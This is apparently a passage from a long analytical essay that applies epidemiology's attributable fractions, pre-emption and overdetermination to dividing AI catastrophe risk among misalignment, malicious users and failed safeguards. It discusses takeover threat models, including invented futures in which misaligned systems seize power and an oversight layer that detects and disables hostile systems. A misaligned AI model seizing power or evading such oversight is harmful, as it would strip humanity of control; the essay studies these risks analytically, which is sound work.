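Recent work in statistics suggests that the lack of cases is only part of the reason shares of AI risk have to be credences, and that even good records would only partly turn them into measurements.

Some researchers who studied rules for dividing responsibility have also tried to measure how often two causes act together. In *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a man who smoked, worked with asbestos and developed lung cancer. They ask how likely it is, given everything we know about what happened to him, that his cancer needed both exposures. They use the Telemark study, which covered 21,319 men, of whom 141 had both exposures and lung cancer. Even assuming that neither exposure ever protects anyone and that there is no confounding, the rates only narrow the probability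 to between 67% and 79%.

The range exists because we can't tell from the data how many men would have fallen ill from either exposure alone. For the same reason, the number in the earlier example could be 21 or 25 out of 35.

To get a single figure, the researchers add a second outcome, such as body weight, that might help to distinguish the different kinds of patient. This gives 71%. However, the Telemark data had no suitable second outcome, so the researchers simulated the men's weights. The 71% therefore illustrates the method rather than describing what happened in Norway. The method also assumes that weights are normally distributed within each kind of patient, with a different mean or spread for each.

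In the 100-futures example, the corresponding figure is 35%, the share of catastrophes that needed both misalignment and malicious users. We know this figure because we chose it, but a real forecaster would have to estimate it from a causal model, and two forecasters with the same removal shares could reach different estimates.

A full record of what happened may not be enough either. *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records* (Zhou and Sun, 2026) considers a chain of three events in which each makes the next more likely. We can think of them as a cooling fault in an industrial reactor, overheating and a shutdown. In the paper's numbers, the second event has a probability of 60% if the first happens and 30% otherwise. The third has a probability of 80% if the second happens and 20% otherwise.

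Suppose a reactor had the fault, overheated and shut down. Among 100 reactors with the fault, 60 overheat. Without the fault, 30 would overheat, and at most all 30 are among those 60. The probability that this reactor would have overheated anyway is therefore at most 30/60, or 50%. By the same reasoning, the probability that it would have shut down if it had not overheated is at most 20/80, or 25%. The probability that it would have shut down without the fault is therefore at most 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 62.5%, and could be zero.

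So the probability that repairing the fault would have prevented the shutdown is between 37.5% and 100%. More observations of the same kind would not narrow this range, but an added assumption can. For example, if we assume that no event in the chain ever prevents the next one, the probability is exactly 37.5%.

Researchers can sometimes get round this problem with AI systems. They could replay the July 2026 attack because they had a copy of the model and knew what it had read. Nobody can rerun a civilisation this way, so a share of catastrophic risk would still depend partly on a causal model, however much evidence a catastrophe left.

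### What a claim must state

The philosopher Toby Ord put the probability that "unaligned artificial intelligence" will cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at about 1 in 10. This estimate specifies an outcome and a period, but *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that Ord doesn't seem to say exactly what he means by "unaligned", and that he gives no other estimate for AI. It is therefore unclear which scenarios the figure covers. Among the 100 futures, the label could apply to the 25 with only a takeover or to all 75 that involve a misaligned system.

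Sienicki and Sienicki say that anyone who gives a probability of catastrophe must specify the event, the setting in which people use the AI, the period, and the evidence and assumptions behind the number. A claim about a share needs the same details, because each can change the result. If civilisation recovered from all 10 wars in the example, a claim about existential catastrophe would concern only the other 90 futures, and misalignment's share would rise from 60% to 67%.

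The date matters because some factors mainly make a catastrophe happen sooner, and these can account for a larger share of the risk by 2050 than by 2100. The forecaster should also say what they assume people will do in the meantime. Beard and colleagues generally assume that people will keep working to reduce risks about as much as they do now, though they suspect this assumption overstates the danger.

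The factor and its absence also need definitions, and people often leave out the second. "Without misalignment" could mean that the same powerful systems exist but do what their developers and users intend, or that nobody builds systems that powerful. The first change prevents 60 of the 100 catastrophes, while the second prevents all 100 because it also removes dangerous capability.

Even the first description may be too vague, because the way we achieve alignment could affect the other causes. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think alignment without this side effect is possible in principle. Suppose that in 10 of the 25 takeover futures, making the system obedient would attract malicious users who could get past the weak safeguards. Alignment would turn those 10 takeovers into misuse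 catastrophes, and misalignment's share would fall from 60% to 50%. It would fall further if obedient systems also caused catastrophes in futures that would otherwise have been safe.

Finally, the claim should say whether the shares may overlap, as removal shares usually do and label shares can't.

In full, the first forecaster's claim would be: "I think the probability of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2100 would be 60% lower if powerful AI systems pursued only the aims their developers and users intended, and if malicious users, safeguards and the risk of war stayed the same. By a catastrophe I mean an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity or permanently ends human influence over the future. Other causes' shares may overlap with this one."

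## Does a cause count if the catastrophe would have come later anyway?

When we calculate a cause's share of the risk "by the end of 2100", a catastrophe in 2035 counts the same as one in 2095. Suppose misuse causes a catastrophe in 2035, and that without it a misaligned system would have caused one in 2045. Removing misuse would still leave a catastrophe by 2100, so this future adds nothing to misuse's attributable fraction. But misuse did cause the 2035 catastrophe, and without it the world would have had ten more years before a catastrophe.

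Epidemiologists face the same problem when an exposure brings on a disease early. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) pointed out that some textbook definitions of "attributable" covered all the cases that an exposure helped to cause, while others covered only the cases that would not have occurred without it.

### Hastened cases and excess cases

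Greenland and Robins imagined a group of veterans exposed to radiation from a nuclear weapons test. Suppose researchers follow them for 20 years, and the radiation never protects anyone. Each exposed person who gets leukaemia in that time belongs to one of three types.

| Type | When the person would have fallen ill without the radiation | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unaffected) | At the same time | A₀ |
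| 1 (hastened) | Later, but still within the 20 years | A₁ |
| 2 (excess) | After the 20 years, or never | A₂ |

If M is the total number of cases under study, then:

Excess fraction = A₂ / M

Etiologic fraction = (A₁ + A₂) / M

The excess fraction is the proportion of cases that would not have occurred by a stated date without the exposure. The etiologic fraction is the proportion of cases that the exposure helped cause, including those it only hastened, so it is always at least as large as the excess fraction. In the 100-futures example, misalignment's 60% is an excess fraction, with the end of 2100 as the stated date.

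In the leukaemia example, 24 exposed people fall ill within the 20 years. None of them does so in the first five years, and six do so in the last five. Without the radiation there would have been 18 cases. Greenland and Robins gave two biological explanations that fit these totals:

- **Ageing.** The radiation made everyone's leukaemia come five years early. The six people who fell ill in the last five years would otherwise have done so after year 20, so they are excess cases. The other 18 would still have fallen ill within the period, but later. The excess fraction is 6/24, or 25%, and the etiologic fraction is 24/24, or 100%.
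- **Mutation.** The radiation caused mutations that led to leukaemia in six people and did nothing to anyone else. The other 18 cases would have happened at the same time without it. Both fractions are 25%.

### Why counting cases is not enough

With a perfect comparison group, the researchers would know to expect 18 cases without radiation. They could then calculate the six excess cases, but not how many of the other 18 the radiation hastened.

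A smaller invented example shows why. Two exposed people fall ill, one in year 5 and the other in year 10. In a perfectly matched unexposed pair, one falls ill in year 10 and the other in year 15. We don't know which unexposed person corresponds to which exposed person, so there are two possible pairings.

| | Ill with the exposure | Ill without it, if it hastened both cases | Ill without it, if it hastened only one |
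|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 |
| Person 2 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 10 |

A 12-year study would find two cases in the exposed pair and one in the unexposed pair, so the excess fraction is 50%. The etiologic fraction is 100% if the exposure hastened both cases and 50% if it hastened only one. The same ambiguity could remain in a study of two million people.

Randomising exposure doesn't help, because it makes the groups comparable but doesn't show when any particular person would otherwise have fallen ill. *Identification of vaccine effects when exposure status is unknown* (2021) notes that the etiologic fraction requires much stronger assumptions than the excess fraction, even in randomised trials. According to Suzuki and Yamamoto's *Attributable fraction and related measures* (2023), a positive attributable fraction is only a lower bound on the etiologic fraction.

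Checking at several dates can raise this minimum. Suppose the ageing explanation is true and 8 of the 24 exposed people had fallen ill by year 10. By year 15, the exposed group had 18 cases and an unexposed group would have 8. The radiation must therefore have hastened at least 10 cases, which rules out the mutation explanation. But 10/24 is only 42%, and the true etiologic fraction is 100%.

Annual rates don't solve the problem either, even though they take account of when people die. Greenland and Robins considered an exposure that halves everyone's remaining life. Suppose unexposed people would live another 40 years on average, with a constant yearly risk of death. Exposed people die at twice that rate, so half of their death rate is due to the exposure. But the exposure hastened every death, which makes the etiologic fraction 100%. After 40 years, 86% of the exposed people have died,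 compared with 63% without the exposure, so the excess fraction is 27%.

The shares for the insulation workers who smoked also came from death rates. Because lung cancer killed only a small proportion of these workers in ten years, those shares should be close to excess fractions, but the etiologic fractions could be higher.

### How the end date changes the answer

*How many are affected?* (Poole, 2010) describes an invented woman who develops liver cancer at the end of year 4 of a study. Without a certain genetic variant, she would have developed it at the end of year 8. The variant raised her risk of cancer within six years, but didn't affect her risk within two years or within 12. Poole calls the choice of period arbitrary, and a researcher who chose 12 years would not count her as an excess case.

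Greenland and Robins give the extreme example of Americans born in 1860 who developed symptoms of rabies. As far as anyone knows, rabies killed all of them, so its etiologic fraction for their deaths is 100%. But its excess fraction over the next 120 years is zero, because none of them would have lived that long even without rabies.

The same thing happens in the invented future where misuse causes a catastrophe in 2035 and misalignment would have caused one in 2045.

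| By the end of | Has a catastrophe happened? | Would one have happened without misuse? | Is misuse an excess cause? | Is it an etiologic cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | No | No | No | No |
| 2040 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2050 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Two forecasters could therefore agree on every event in this future and still disagree about whether to include it in misuse's share, because one is thinking about 2040 and the other about 2050.

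Someone who thinks that misalignment will almost certainly cause a catastrophe eventually should expect misuse's excess fraction to shrink towards zero as the period gets longer, however many catastrophes misuse causes first. But dangerous capability is in every pie, so both of its fractions are 100% however long the period is.

### When one cause forestalls another

Greenland and Robins also described a soldier at the Battle of the Somme. A machine-gun bullet kills him instantly, and ten seconds later an artillery shell explodes in his trench. The bullet caused his death whether he would otherwise have died from the shell or lived another 70 years.

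Philosophers call this pre-emption: one cause produces the outcome and thereby stops another from doing so. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* puts the idea in terms of causal pies. An exposure is an etiologic cause of a case if it belongs to the first pie that is complete. The case is also an excess case if no pie without the exposure would be complete by the end of the study. (If two pies are complete at the same moment, neither forestalls the other, and the case needs separate treatment.)

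Poole pointed out that if the woman with liver cancer had really acquired every slice of a second pie in year 8, she should have developed liver cancer again. She didn't, so some slice must have been missing, and it may simply have been the absence of an earlier cancer. Similarly, a misaligned system can't seize power in 2045 from a civilisation that collapsed in 2035. The takeover pie must therefore include the absence of an earlier collapse, which we can put under Q₁. If civilisation recovered from a catastrophe, a second one could follow, so a forecaster would have to say whether the shares cover only the first.

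The order of events also matters in the 100-futures example. In 15 of the futures, misalignment, malicious users and failed safeguards are all present. If they appear at different times, the first two complete a pie and the last comes too late to contribute. If each is last in five of the 15 futures, each is an etiologic cause in the other ten.

| | Excess fraction by 2100 | Etiologic fraction |
|---|---|---|
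| Misalignment | 60% | 70% |
| Malicious users | 50% | 60% |
| Failed safeguards | 40% | 50% |

If the causes appeared in a different order, misalignment's etiologic fraction could be between 60% and 75%. It would be 75%, the same as its involvement share, if misalignment were never the last cause to appear.

### What caused this particular catastrophe?

Philosophers distinguish token causation, which concerns what caused a particular event, from type causation, which concerns what causes such events in general. Pre-emption, where one cause produces an effect that another would otherwise have produced, is a well-known difficulty for theories of token causation. By 2050 there would have been a catastrophe with or without misuse, so a simple but-for test implies that misuse didn't cause the catastrophe.

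According to *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), philosophers now universally accept that an event can have a cause even if it would have happened without that cause. David Lewis argued for this with examples of pre-emption. His own 1973 theory also ran into trouble with such cases, and he later proposed what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* calls a "fairly radical revision".

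One remedy is to include a date in the outcome, as the excess fraction does. Misuse then passes the but-for test for "a catastrophe by 2040". Another remedy, developed by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, is to ask what would happen without the cause while holding certain other facts fixed. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* illustrates this with Batman, who dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball hits him. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him. But the cannonball didn't actually kill him, and if we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives. The heart attack is therefore a cause of his death.

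The same test works for the catastrophe of 2035. No AI takeover actually happened, so we hold that fixed. If we then remove the misuse, there is no catastrophe, so misuse is a cause. If we remove the misalignment instead, the misuse catastrophe still happens in 2035, so misalignment is not a cause.

However, the answer can depend on how much detail the model contains. *Criteria for the characterization of token causation* (VanderWeele, 2009) discusses an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If the model includes only the two throws and the shattering, Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition counts both throws as causes. If it also includes which rock hits the bottle, only Suzy's throw counts. Halpern and Pearl accepted that a claim about causes is true only relative to a model, and *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*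 (2011) accepts that this makes such judgements subjective.

VanderWeele objected that people who knew only that both children threw rocks would say they couldn't tell whose throw broke the bottle, rather than name both and then change their minds when they learned more. This seems right for AI forecasts too. Someone who predicts that the world will contain both malicious users and misaligned systems, but doesn't know which would cause a catastrophe first, has not said enough to determine an etiologic fraction.

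Even the etiologic fraction can miss a death that the exposure caused, as another of VanderWeele's examples shows. A man is about to suffocate. A doctor gives him an injection that lets him breathe but causes a fatal allergic reaction, and he dies at exactly the moment he would have suffocated. The injection killed him but did not hasten his death, so he is an unaffected case under Greenland and Robins's definitions.

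Such coincidences must be rare. But Greenland and Robins acknowledged that their types ignore any change in severity that leaves the timing the same, and this related gap could matter more. If misalignment made a recoverable catastrophe permanent without changing its date, the etiologic fraction for "a catastrophe" would not include this effect. We could avoid this by treating permanent catastrophes as a separate outcome.

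Philosophers and computer scientists are still refining these definitions. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) lists several recent versions. In one, a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set, which is close to Mackie's idea. A 2025 extension covers models in which the causes do not fully determine the outcome.

### Which measure to use

The excess fraction is the right measure for planning to prevent something by a certain date. Greenland and Robins gave the example of deaths during labour and oxytocin, a drug that strengthens contractions. For public health, it matters whether a death occurs before the end of the delivery. If the drug only brought an inevitable death forward by a few minutes, that might help explain how the drug works, but it would not count against the drug's safety. Similarly, a government that wants to know how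 much deterring malicious users would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 needs an excess fraction for 2050.

The etiologic fraction is better for explaining what happened. A historian of the 2035 catastrophe would write about the people who misused AI and the safeguards that failed to stop them, and would treat the takeover that might have followed as speculation. The etiologic fraction is usually better for assigning blame too. Someone who shoots a dying man has still killed him, and *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* notes that courts count an exposure as a cause if the outcome would have happened later without it.

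Neither fraction shows how much time was lost. The etiologic fraction for death is close to 100% for two inherited diseases, Tay–Sachs and Huntington's, but children with Tay–Sachs die very young, while people with the gene for Huntington's usually live well into adulthood. Greenland and Robins therefore suggested measuring years of life lost when timing is important.

Years lost are also easier to estimate than the etiologic fraction. In the example with two exposed people, the total loss is ten years of healthy life whether the exposure hastened both cases by five years or one case by ten. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* (Morfeld, 2004) shows that researchers with a good comparison group can estimate the total years of life lost, provided the exposure never prevents a death. Estimating the years lost to one cause of death, such as lung cancer, or among people who died at a certain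 age requires untestable assumptions.

A hypothetical case shows how much the choice of measure can matter for AI. It has ten equally likely futures, each with a catastrophe in 2035. One policy would postpone all ten catastrophes to 2045. Another would postpone only one, but to 2055.

| | Postpone all ten to 2045 | Postpone one to 2055 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophes prevented by 2040 | 100% | 10% |
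| Catastrophes prevented by 2050 | 0% | 10% |
| Average years gained | 10 | 2 |

The first policy seems useless if we count only catastrophes by 2050, although it gives everyone ten more years. But if the second policy prevented its one catastrophe for good, and civilisation in that future then lasted more than 100 years longer than it otherwise would have, the second policy would gain more years on average than the first. Years gained can therefore depend heavily on guesses about the distant future, which an excess fraction for 2050 leaves out.

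Adding more years of life is not always more valuable, either. Greenland and Robins pointed out that homelessness would be a serious concern as a cause of death even if housing some people extended their lives only a little. For example, someone saved from freezing by a dormitory may soon die of the effects of alcoholism.

Postponing a catastrophe also differs from postponing a death from old age, because people may be able to use the extra time to prevent the catastrophe. The claim that misalignment would have caused a catastrophe in 2045 is true only if nobody would have solved misalignment between 2035 and 2045. If there were a 30% chance that somebody would, removing misuse would bring a 30% chance of avoiding catastrophe through 2050. This future would then add 30% of its weight to misuse's excess fraction for 2050, instead of nothing.

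## What happens to the shares when more than one route to catastrophe is complete?

In the invented future where misuse causes a catastrophe in 2035, a misaligned system would have caused one by 2050 anyway, so that future adds nothing to misuse's excess fraction for 2050. This is an example of overdetermination, in which more than one sufficient cause is complete, or would be by the end date, so removing one leaves another. Some writers use the word only for sufficient causes that are completed at the same moment, and call the wider situation "redundancy". Overdetermination lowers attributable fractions, sometimes to zero, without making any of the causes less dangerous.

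### How pies come to overlap

*Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* shows that two pies are more often complete in the same person when their background slices are more common. Suppose everyone in a group has an exposure, E. One pie contains E and U₁, and another contains U₂ and U₃. If each background slice is present in 40% of people, independently of the others, both pies are complete in 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, of the group. If U₂ is instead present in 60% of people, the overlap is 9.6%.

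If the second pie instead contains U₁ and U₄, again at 40% each, it is still complete in 16% of people. But both pies now contain U₁, so everyone who completes the second pie also completes the one with E. This raises the overlap from 6.4% to 16%.

A common cause further back has a similar effect. For example, a race between AI companies might lead to both misaligned systems and poor protection against malicious users. Futures with one problem would then be more likely to have the other.

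Poole doubted that anyone needed causal pies to explain something so simple. In *Author's response to Poole, C. Commentary*, Gatto, Campbell and Schwartz (2010) replied that a list of potential outcomes doesn't show where the overlap comes from. They argued that some overlap is inevitable and seems to grow as a disease has more pies and the pies share more slices.

Even a little overlap can hide much of a cause's effect. In a hypothetical study from *Redundant causation*, 100 people with a genetic variant each have a counterpart identical except for the variant. Over 12 years, five people with the variant and three of the counterparts develop liver cancer, so the excess fraction is 2/5, or 40%. But the variant helped cause three of the five cases, so the etiologic fraction is 60%. In one of those three cases, a pie without the variant was also complete before the study ended, so the counterpart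 fell ill too. The excess fraction would fall to 20% if the same were true of a second case. If it were true of all three, both groups would have five cases and the variant would seem to have no effect.

The same paper describes how overlap could lead to a failed health campaign. Children in some population eat food contaminated with aflatoxin, a poison made by mould, and many of them later catch hepatitis C and drink alcohol. Researchers overlook the aflatoxin, identify alcohol as a cause of liver cancer and persuade people to drink less. The cancer rate hardly falls, because the pie with aflatoxin is still complete in most of the people who would have fallen ill. The researchers could have predicted this from alcohol's attributable fraction in that population, which would be close to zero. A low fraction means that removing the factor will achieve little, but it doesn't show that the factor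 is harmless.

### When every share is zero

If every catastrophic future contained both a misaligned system that could seize power without malicious users and malicious users who could cause a catastrophe without a misaligned system, removing misalignment or misuse alone would prevent none of these catastrophes. The last row of this table shows that case, and the other rows show less extreme versions.

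| Misalignment route only | Misuse route only | Both routes | Misalignment's share | Misuse's share | Sum | Joint fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 futures | 50 futures | 0 futures | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 25 | 25 | 50 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In the last row, each factor accounts for 0% of the risk because removing either one alone would prevent no catastrophes, although removing both would prevent all of them. Eliminating misuse would raise misalignment's share from 0% to 100% without making misalignment any more common.

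Real disputes are likely to involve a mixture of futures that need both factors and futures in which either is enough. These push the sum in opposite directions. As long as neither factor ever prevents a catastrophe:

AF(M) + AF(U) − AF(M and U together) = share that needed both − share that only removing both would prevent

In the 100-futures example, the shares of misalignment and malicious users add up to 110%, but their joint fraction is 90%. The 20-point difference equals the 35 futures that needed both causes, minus the 15 in which M, U and S were all present.

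### The 15 futures with three complete pies

In those 15 futures, removing only misalignment (M), only malicious users (U) or only failed safeguards (S) always leaves a complete pie.

| Removed | Still present | Pies still complete | Catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | M, U and S | Takeover, misuse and combined | Yes |
| M | U and S | Misuse | Yes |
| U | M and S | Takeover | Yes |
| S | M and U | Combined | Yes |
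| Any two | One of the three | None | No |

Fischer notes in *Three Concepts of Actual Causation* that acting on one of several causes like these won't prevent the effect unless we combine it with other interventions. Preventing these 15 catastrophes takes two successful policies, and the first will seem to have achieved nothing there.

If only the first completed pie produced the catastrophe, each of the 15 futures counts towards a cause's causal share (its etiologic fraction) only when the cause belongs to the pie completed first in that future.

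| Pie that acted in all 15 futures | M's causal share | U's causal share | S's causal share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover (M and S) | 75% | 50% | 55% | 180% |
| Misuse (U and S) | 60% | 65% | 55% | 180% |
| Combined (M and U) | 75% | 65% | 40% | 180% |

M's causal share is therefore still between 60% and 75%, U's is between 50% and 65%, and S's is between 40% and 55%. The three can't all be at the top of their ranges, because each pie contains only two of them. If different pies acted in different futures, the total would still be 180%.

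If M, U and S were all in place before AI systems became powerful enough to do catastrophic harm, the arrival of dangerous capability would complete all three pies at once, and none would come first. Philosophers disagree about whether each factor is a cause in such cases or whether the factors are a cause only together. Schaffer argues in *Overdetermining Causes* that when two rocks shatter a window at the same moment, each throw is a cause. If the same is true of M, U and S, their shares are all at the top of their ranges, but if they are causes only collectively, their individual shares stay at the bottom. The same policies would prevent the catastrophes in either case.

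### The disjunctive argument

In a conjunctive model, a disaster happens only if several conditions all hold, while in a disjunctive model any one of several conditions is enough. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives Carlsmith's six conditions as an example of a conjunctive model of AI risk and Nate Soares's views as an example of a disjunctive one.

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), writing as So8res (2022), put the probability of ruin from AGI within our lifetimes at more than 90%, because he thought so many things must go right for humanity to survive. The world must allow some workable plan for using AGI safely, and a leading organisation must have enough time to carry it out. Researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. The organisation that builds AGI must be able to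 tell real solutions from fake ones and must not leak its technology. If survival requires all of these conditions, failing to meet any one of them is enough for ruin.

Such a model implies that each cause has a low share on its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that survival has four requirements, each with an independent 50% chance of being met. Humanity survives in only one of the 16 equally likely futures. Exactly one requirement fails in four of the other 15, and at least two fail in the remaining 11. Each failure is therefore a but-for cause of catastrophe in only one of the 15, which gives it a share of about 7%. The four shares add up to about 27%, though the joint fraction is 100%.

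| Requirements already guaranteed | Chance of survival | Chance of ruin | Share of that ruin removed by guaranteeing one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25% | 93.75% | 7% |
| One | 12.5% | 87.5% | 14% |
| Two | 25% | 75% | 33% |
| Three | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Each step doubles the chance of survival, so the first is worth taking even though it removes only 7% of the ruin.

### Are the failures really separate?

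Soares expected critics to object that the requirements are correlated, so multiplying their probabilities understates the chance of survival. He agreed, but he thought they are correlated mainly through humanity's general competence, which he rated very low. As evidence of this, he cited the US government's response to COVID-19, including a ban on private testing, and the small amount of serious research on alignment.

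In the invented example, correlation reaches its limit if a single coin toss decides whether humanity is competent. If it is, all four requirements are met; otherwise, all four fail. Each requirement still has a 50% chance of being met, but the probability of ruin falls from 94% to 50%. Each single failure's share of the risk falls from 7% to 0%, because the other three failures always occur with it. Incompetence accounts for 100% of the risk.

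The high estimate therefore depends more on Soares's judgement of human competence than on the length of his list. He acknowledged that his argument would fail if humanity rapidly became much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else. One government's handling of a pandemic is weak evidence that this won't happen.

The failures may also share a component. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, agrees with Soares that alignment is hard, but points out that many of Soares's scenarios depend on that difficulty, so the argument is less disjunctive than it might seem. If alignment were easy, for instance, a company would need less of a lead over its rivals, and it would matter less if its managers were bad at judging alignment research.

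Soares himself noted that some requirements can substitute for others. A good enough technical solution might make up for poor coordination between countries. In that case, poor coordination isn't sufficient for ruin by itself, and a pie needs both failures. With just two requirements, each with an independent 50% chance of being met, the difference is large:

| What is enough for ruin | Chance of ruin | Each failure's share | Sum |
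|---|---|---|---|
| Either failure | 75% | 33% | 67% |
| Only both failures together | 25% | 100% | 200% |

To show that a failure is a separate route, someone must argue that it would lead to ruin even if everything else went well. Soares's list of things he thinks must go right, which he called a toy model, doesn't include that argument for each item.

A commenter on the post raised another gap. Soares had assumed, without saying so, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence should be easy to surpass. His example was AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that took about 72 hours of playing against itself to outdo what people had learned about the game in 2,500 years. He called this a strong hint rather than a proof. Go has fixed rules and a program can play millions of games against itself, neither of which is true of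 a conflict with humanity.

MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that this step is disjunctive too, because AGI would have many advantages, such as speed and mathematical ability, and any one of them would be enough for it to quickly outperform humans in science and engineering. If so, a single slice of the pie is overdetermined. Removing one advantage would change nothing, so each would have a share of 0%, while dangerous capability as a whole would still have a share of 100%. But outperforming scientists is not the same as defeating humanity, so this does not fully answer the commenter's objection.

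### Does the form of the argument matter?

*AI doom is not only disjunctive* objects that we can describe any event as a chain of "ands" or a list of "ors", so the form means little without the probabilities. Ten independent conditions that are each 99% likely will all hold about 90% of the time. Soares's own numbers support this objection. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he took a three-condition version of Carlsmith's conjunctive argument and assigned probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Carlsmith's figure for the same conditions was about 5%.

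*AI doom is not only disjunctive* suggests using both forms. Four things must go wrong together for one AGI project to cause a catastrophe, and the post puts the probability of this at 5.25% for the first project. But people will build many AGIs, and a catastrophe from any of them is enough, so the post's overall estimate is about 25%.

This kind of disjunction hardly lowers the shares. Five independent projects with a 5.25% risk each would give a total risk of 24%. Each project would account for 18% of that total, and the shares would add up to 90%, because two projects would rarely both be on course to cause a catastrophe. The sum falls far below the joint fraction only when the separate routes are likely enough that two or more are often complete at once.

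Soares's 90% covers only misalignment. He left out misuse because he thought its risks would be much more manageable if humanity got everything on his list right. But even someone who thinks misuse is very dangerous will give it a small share if they are as pessimistic about misalignment as Soares is. Suppose the misuse route is complete in 30% of all futures, independently of the misalignment route:

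| Misalignment route complete in | Chance of catastrophe | Chance without misuse | Misuse's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of futures | 37% | 10% | 73% |
| 90% of futures | 93% | 90% | 3% |

Two forecasters who agree completely about misuse could therefore attribute 73% and 3% of the risk to it, only because they disagree about misalignment.

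## How much of the risk would be removed by blocking one shared component?

When more than one pie is complete, removing a slice from one of them leaves the others complete. But if they all contain the same slice, removing it leaves none of them complete.

*Causal inference based on counterfactuals* uses cholera as an example. If contaminated water is in every pie for the disease, its attributable fraction is 100%, and clean water prevents every case, even if nobody knows the other slices.

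A slice that is missing from even one pie usually has a smaller share. Sienicki and Sienicki give a similar warning about AI. Blocking an essential step can reduce the risk from one pathway, but any claim about the overall risk also requires examining other routes and shared vulnerabilities.

### Blocking one cause or two

In the 100-futures example, blocking any two of misalignment (M), malicious users (U) and failed safeguards (S) prevents 90 catastrophes and leaves only the ten wars, because the takeover, misuse and combined pies each need two of the three.

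How much the second step achieves depends on the first:

| Blocked first | Catastrophes prevented | Extra from then blocking M | Extra from then blocking U | Extra from then blocking S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 60 | – | 30 | 30 |
| U | 50 | 40 | – | 40 |
| S | 40 | 50 | 50 | – |

Once two of the three are blocked, blocking the third removes no further risk. A government that could afford to block two should therefore choose the cheapest pair, even if that pair leaves out misalignment, which has the largest single share.

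Blocking dangerous capability (D) would prevent all 100 catastrophes, but that doesn't mean anyone could do it, or that it would be worth what people would give up. AI systems too weak to cause a catastrophe might also be too weak for much of the medical research that people want from them.

We can also make a cause harmless by leaving it in place and removing its partners. VanderWeele cautions that this is hard when the cause is in many pies. In the example, even if the safeguards met the standard in every future, misalignment would still help cause 50 catastrophes in combination with malicious users. To make dangerous capability harmless, we would have to prevent war and also block two of M, U and S.

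### When any one of four layers is enough

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity could survive the next few thousand years:

- **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research that would make them extremely powerful.
- **Alignment.** Extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
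- **Oversight.** People can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

They treat these as four layers of safety, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. They count near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy as destruction. The model therefore has a single pie, with the failure of each layer as a slice. Preventing any one failure would remove all of the risk, so each failure has a share of 100%, and the four shares add up to 400%.

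This is the reverse of the disjunctive argument, in which any one failure is enough for ruin. With four independent conditions that each have a 50% chance of holding, the two models give very different results:

| | Survival needs all four | Survival needs any one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ruin | 93.75% | 6.25% |
| Share of each failure | 7% | 100% |
| Sum of the shares | 27% | 400% |

A cause can thus have the largest possible share of a fairly small risk, or a small share of a very large one.

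To estimate the risk, Cappelen and colleagues multiply together the probabilities that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. An optimist who gives every layer a 90% chance of working puts the risk at 1 in 10,000, while a pessimist who gives every layer a 10% chance puts it at 66%. Cappelen and colleagues think the optimist's figures are unreasonable because each layer faces serious problems, and that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". On all these estimates, each of the four layers has a 100% share of the risk.

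Equal shares don't help in choosing which layer to strengthen, but the effects of small improvements differ between layers. One of the paper's imaginary forecasters gives the technical plateau a 10% chance, the cultural plateau 20%, alignment 50% and oversight 40%, so the risk that all four fail is 21.6%. Adding ten percentage points to the technical plateau would reduce the risk to 19.2%, while adding ten to alignment would reduce it to 17.3%. Alignment has the larger effect because ten points is a fifth of its 50% chance of failure, but only a ninth of the technical plateau's 90%.

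Vredenburgh replied in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) that a technical plateau might not be enough. The model fits what the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls decisive risks, in which someone or something with centralised control causes an abrupt catastrophe. But risk can also accumulate, because governments, companies and armies might come to depend on many interconnected AI systems, none of them extremely powerful, until a shock brought down institutions that had slowly become fragile. Vredenburgh compares this to a financial crisis, which can happen without any bank planning it.

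If this is right, there is a second pie without the failure of the technical plateau. Suppose it were the only complete pie in 20 of every 100 catastrophes. A technical plateau would then prevent only the other 80, and the share of the risk attributed to its failure would fall from 100% to 80%. Other safeguards would matter too. Vredenburgh suggests monitoring whole systems for fragility, much as central banks test whether commercial banks could withstand a shock.

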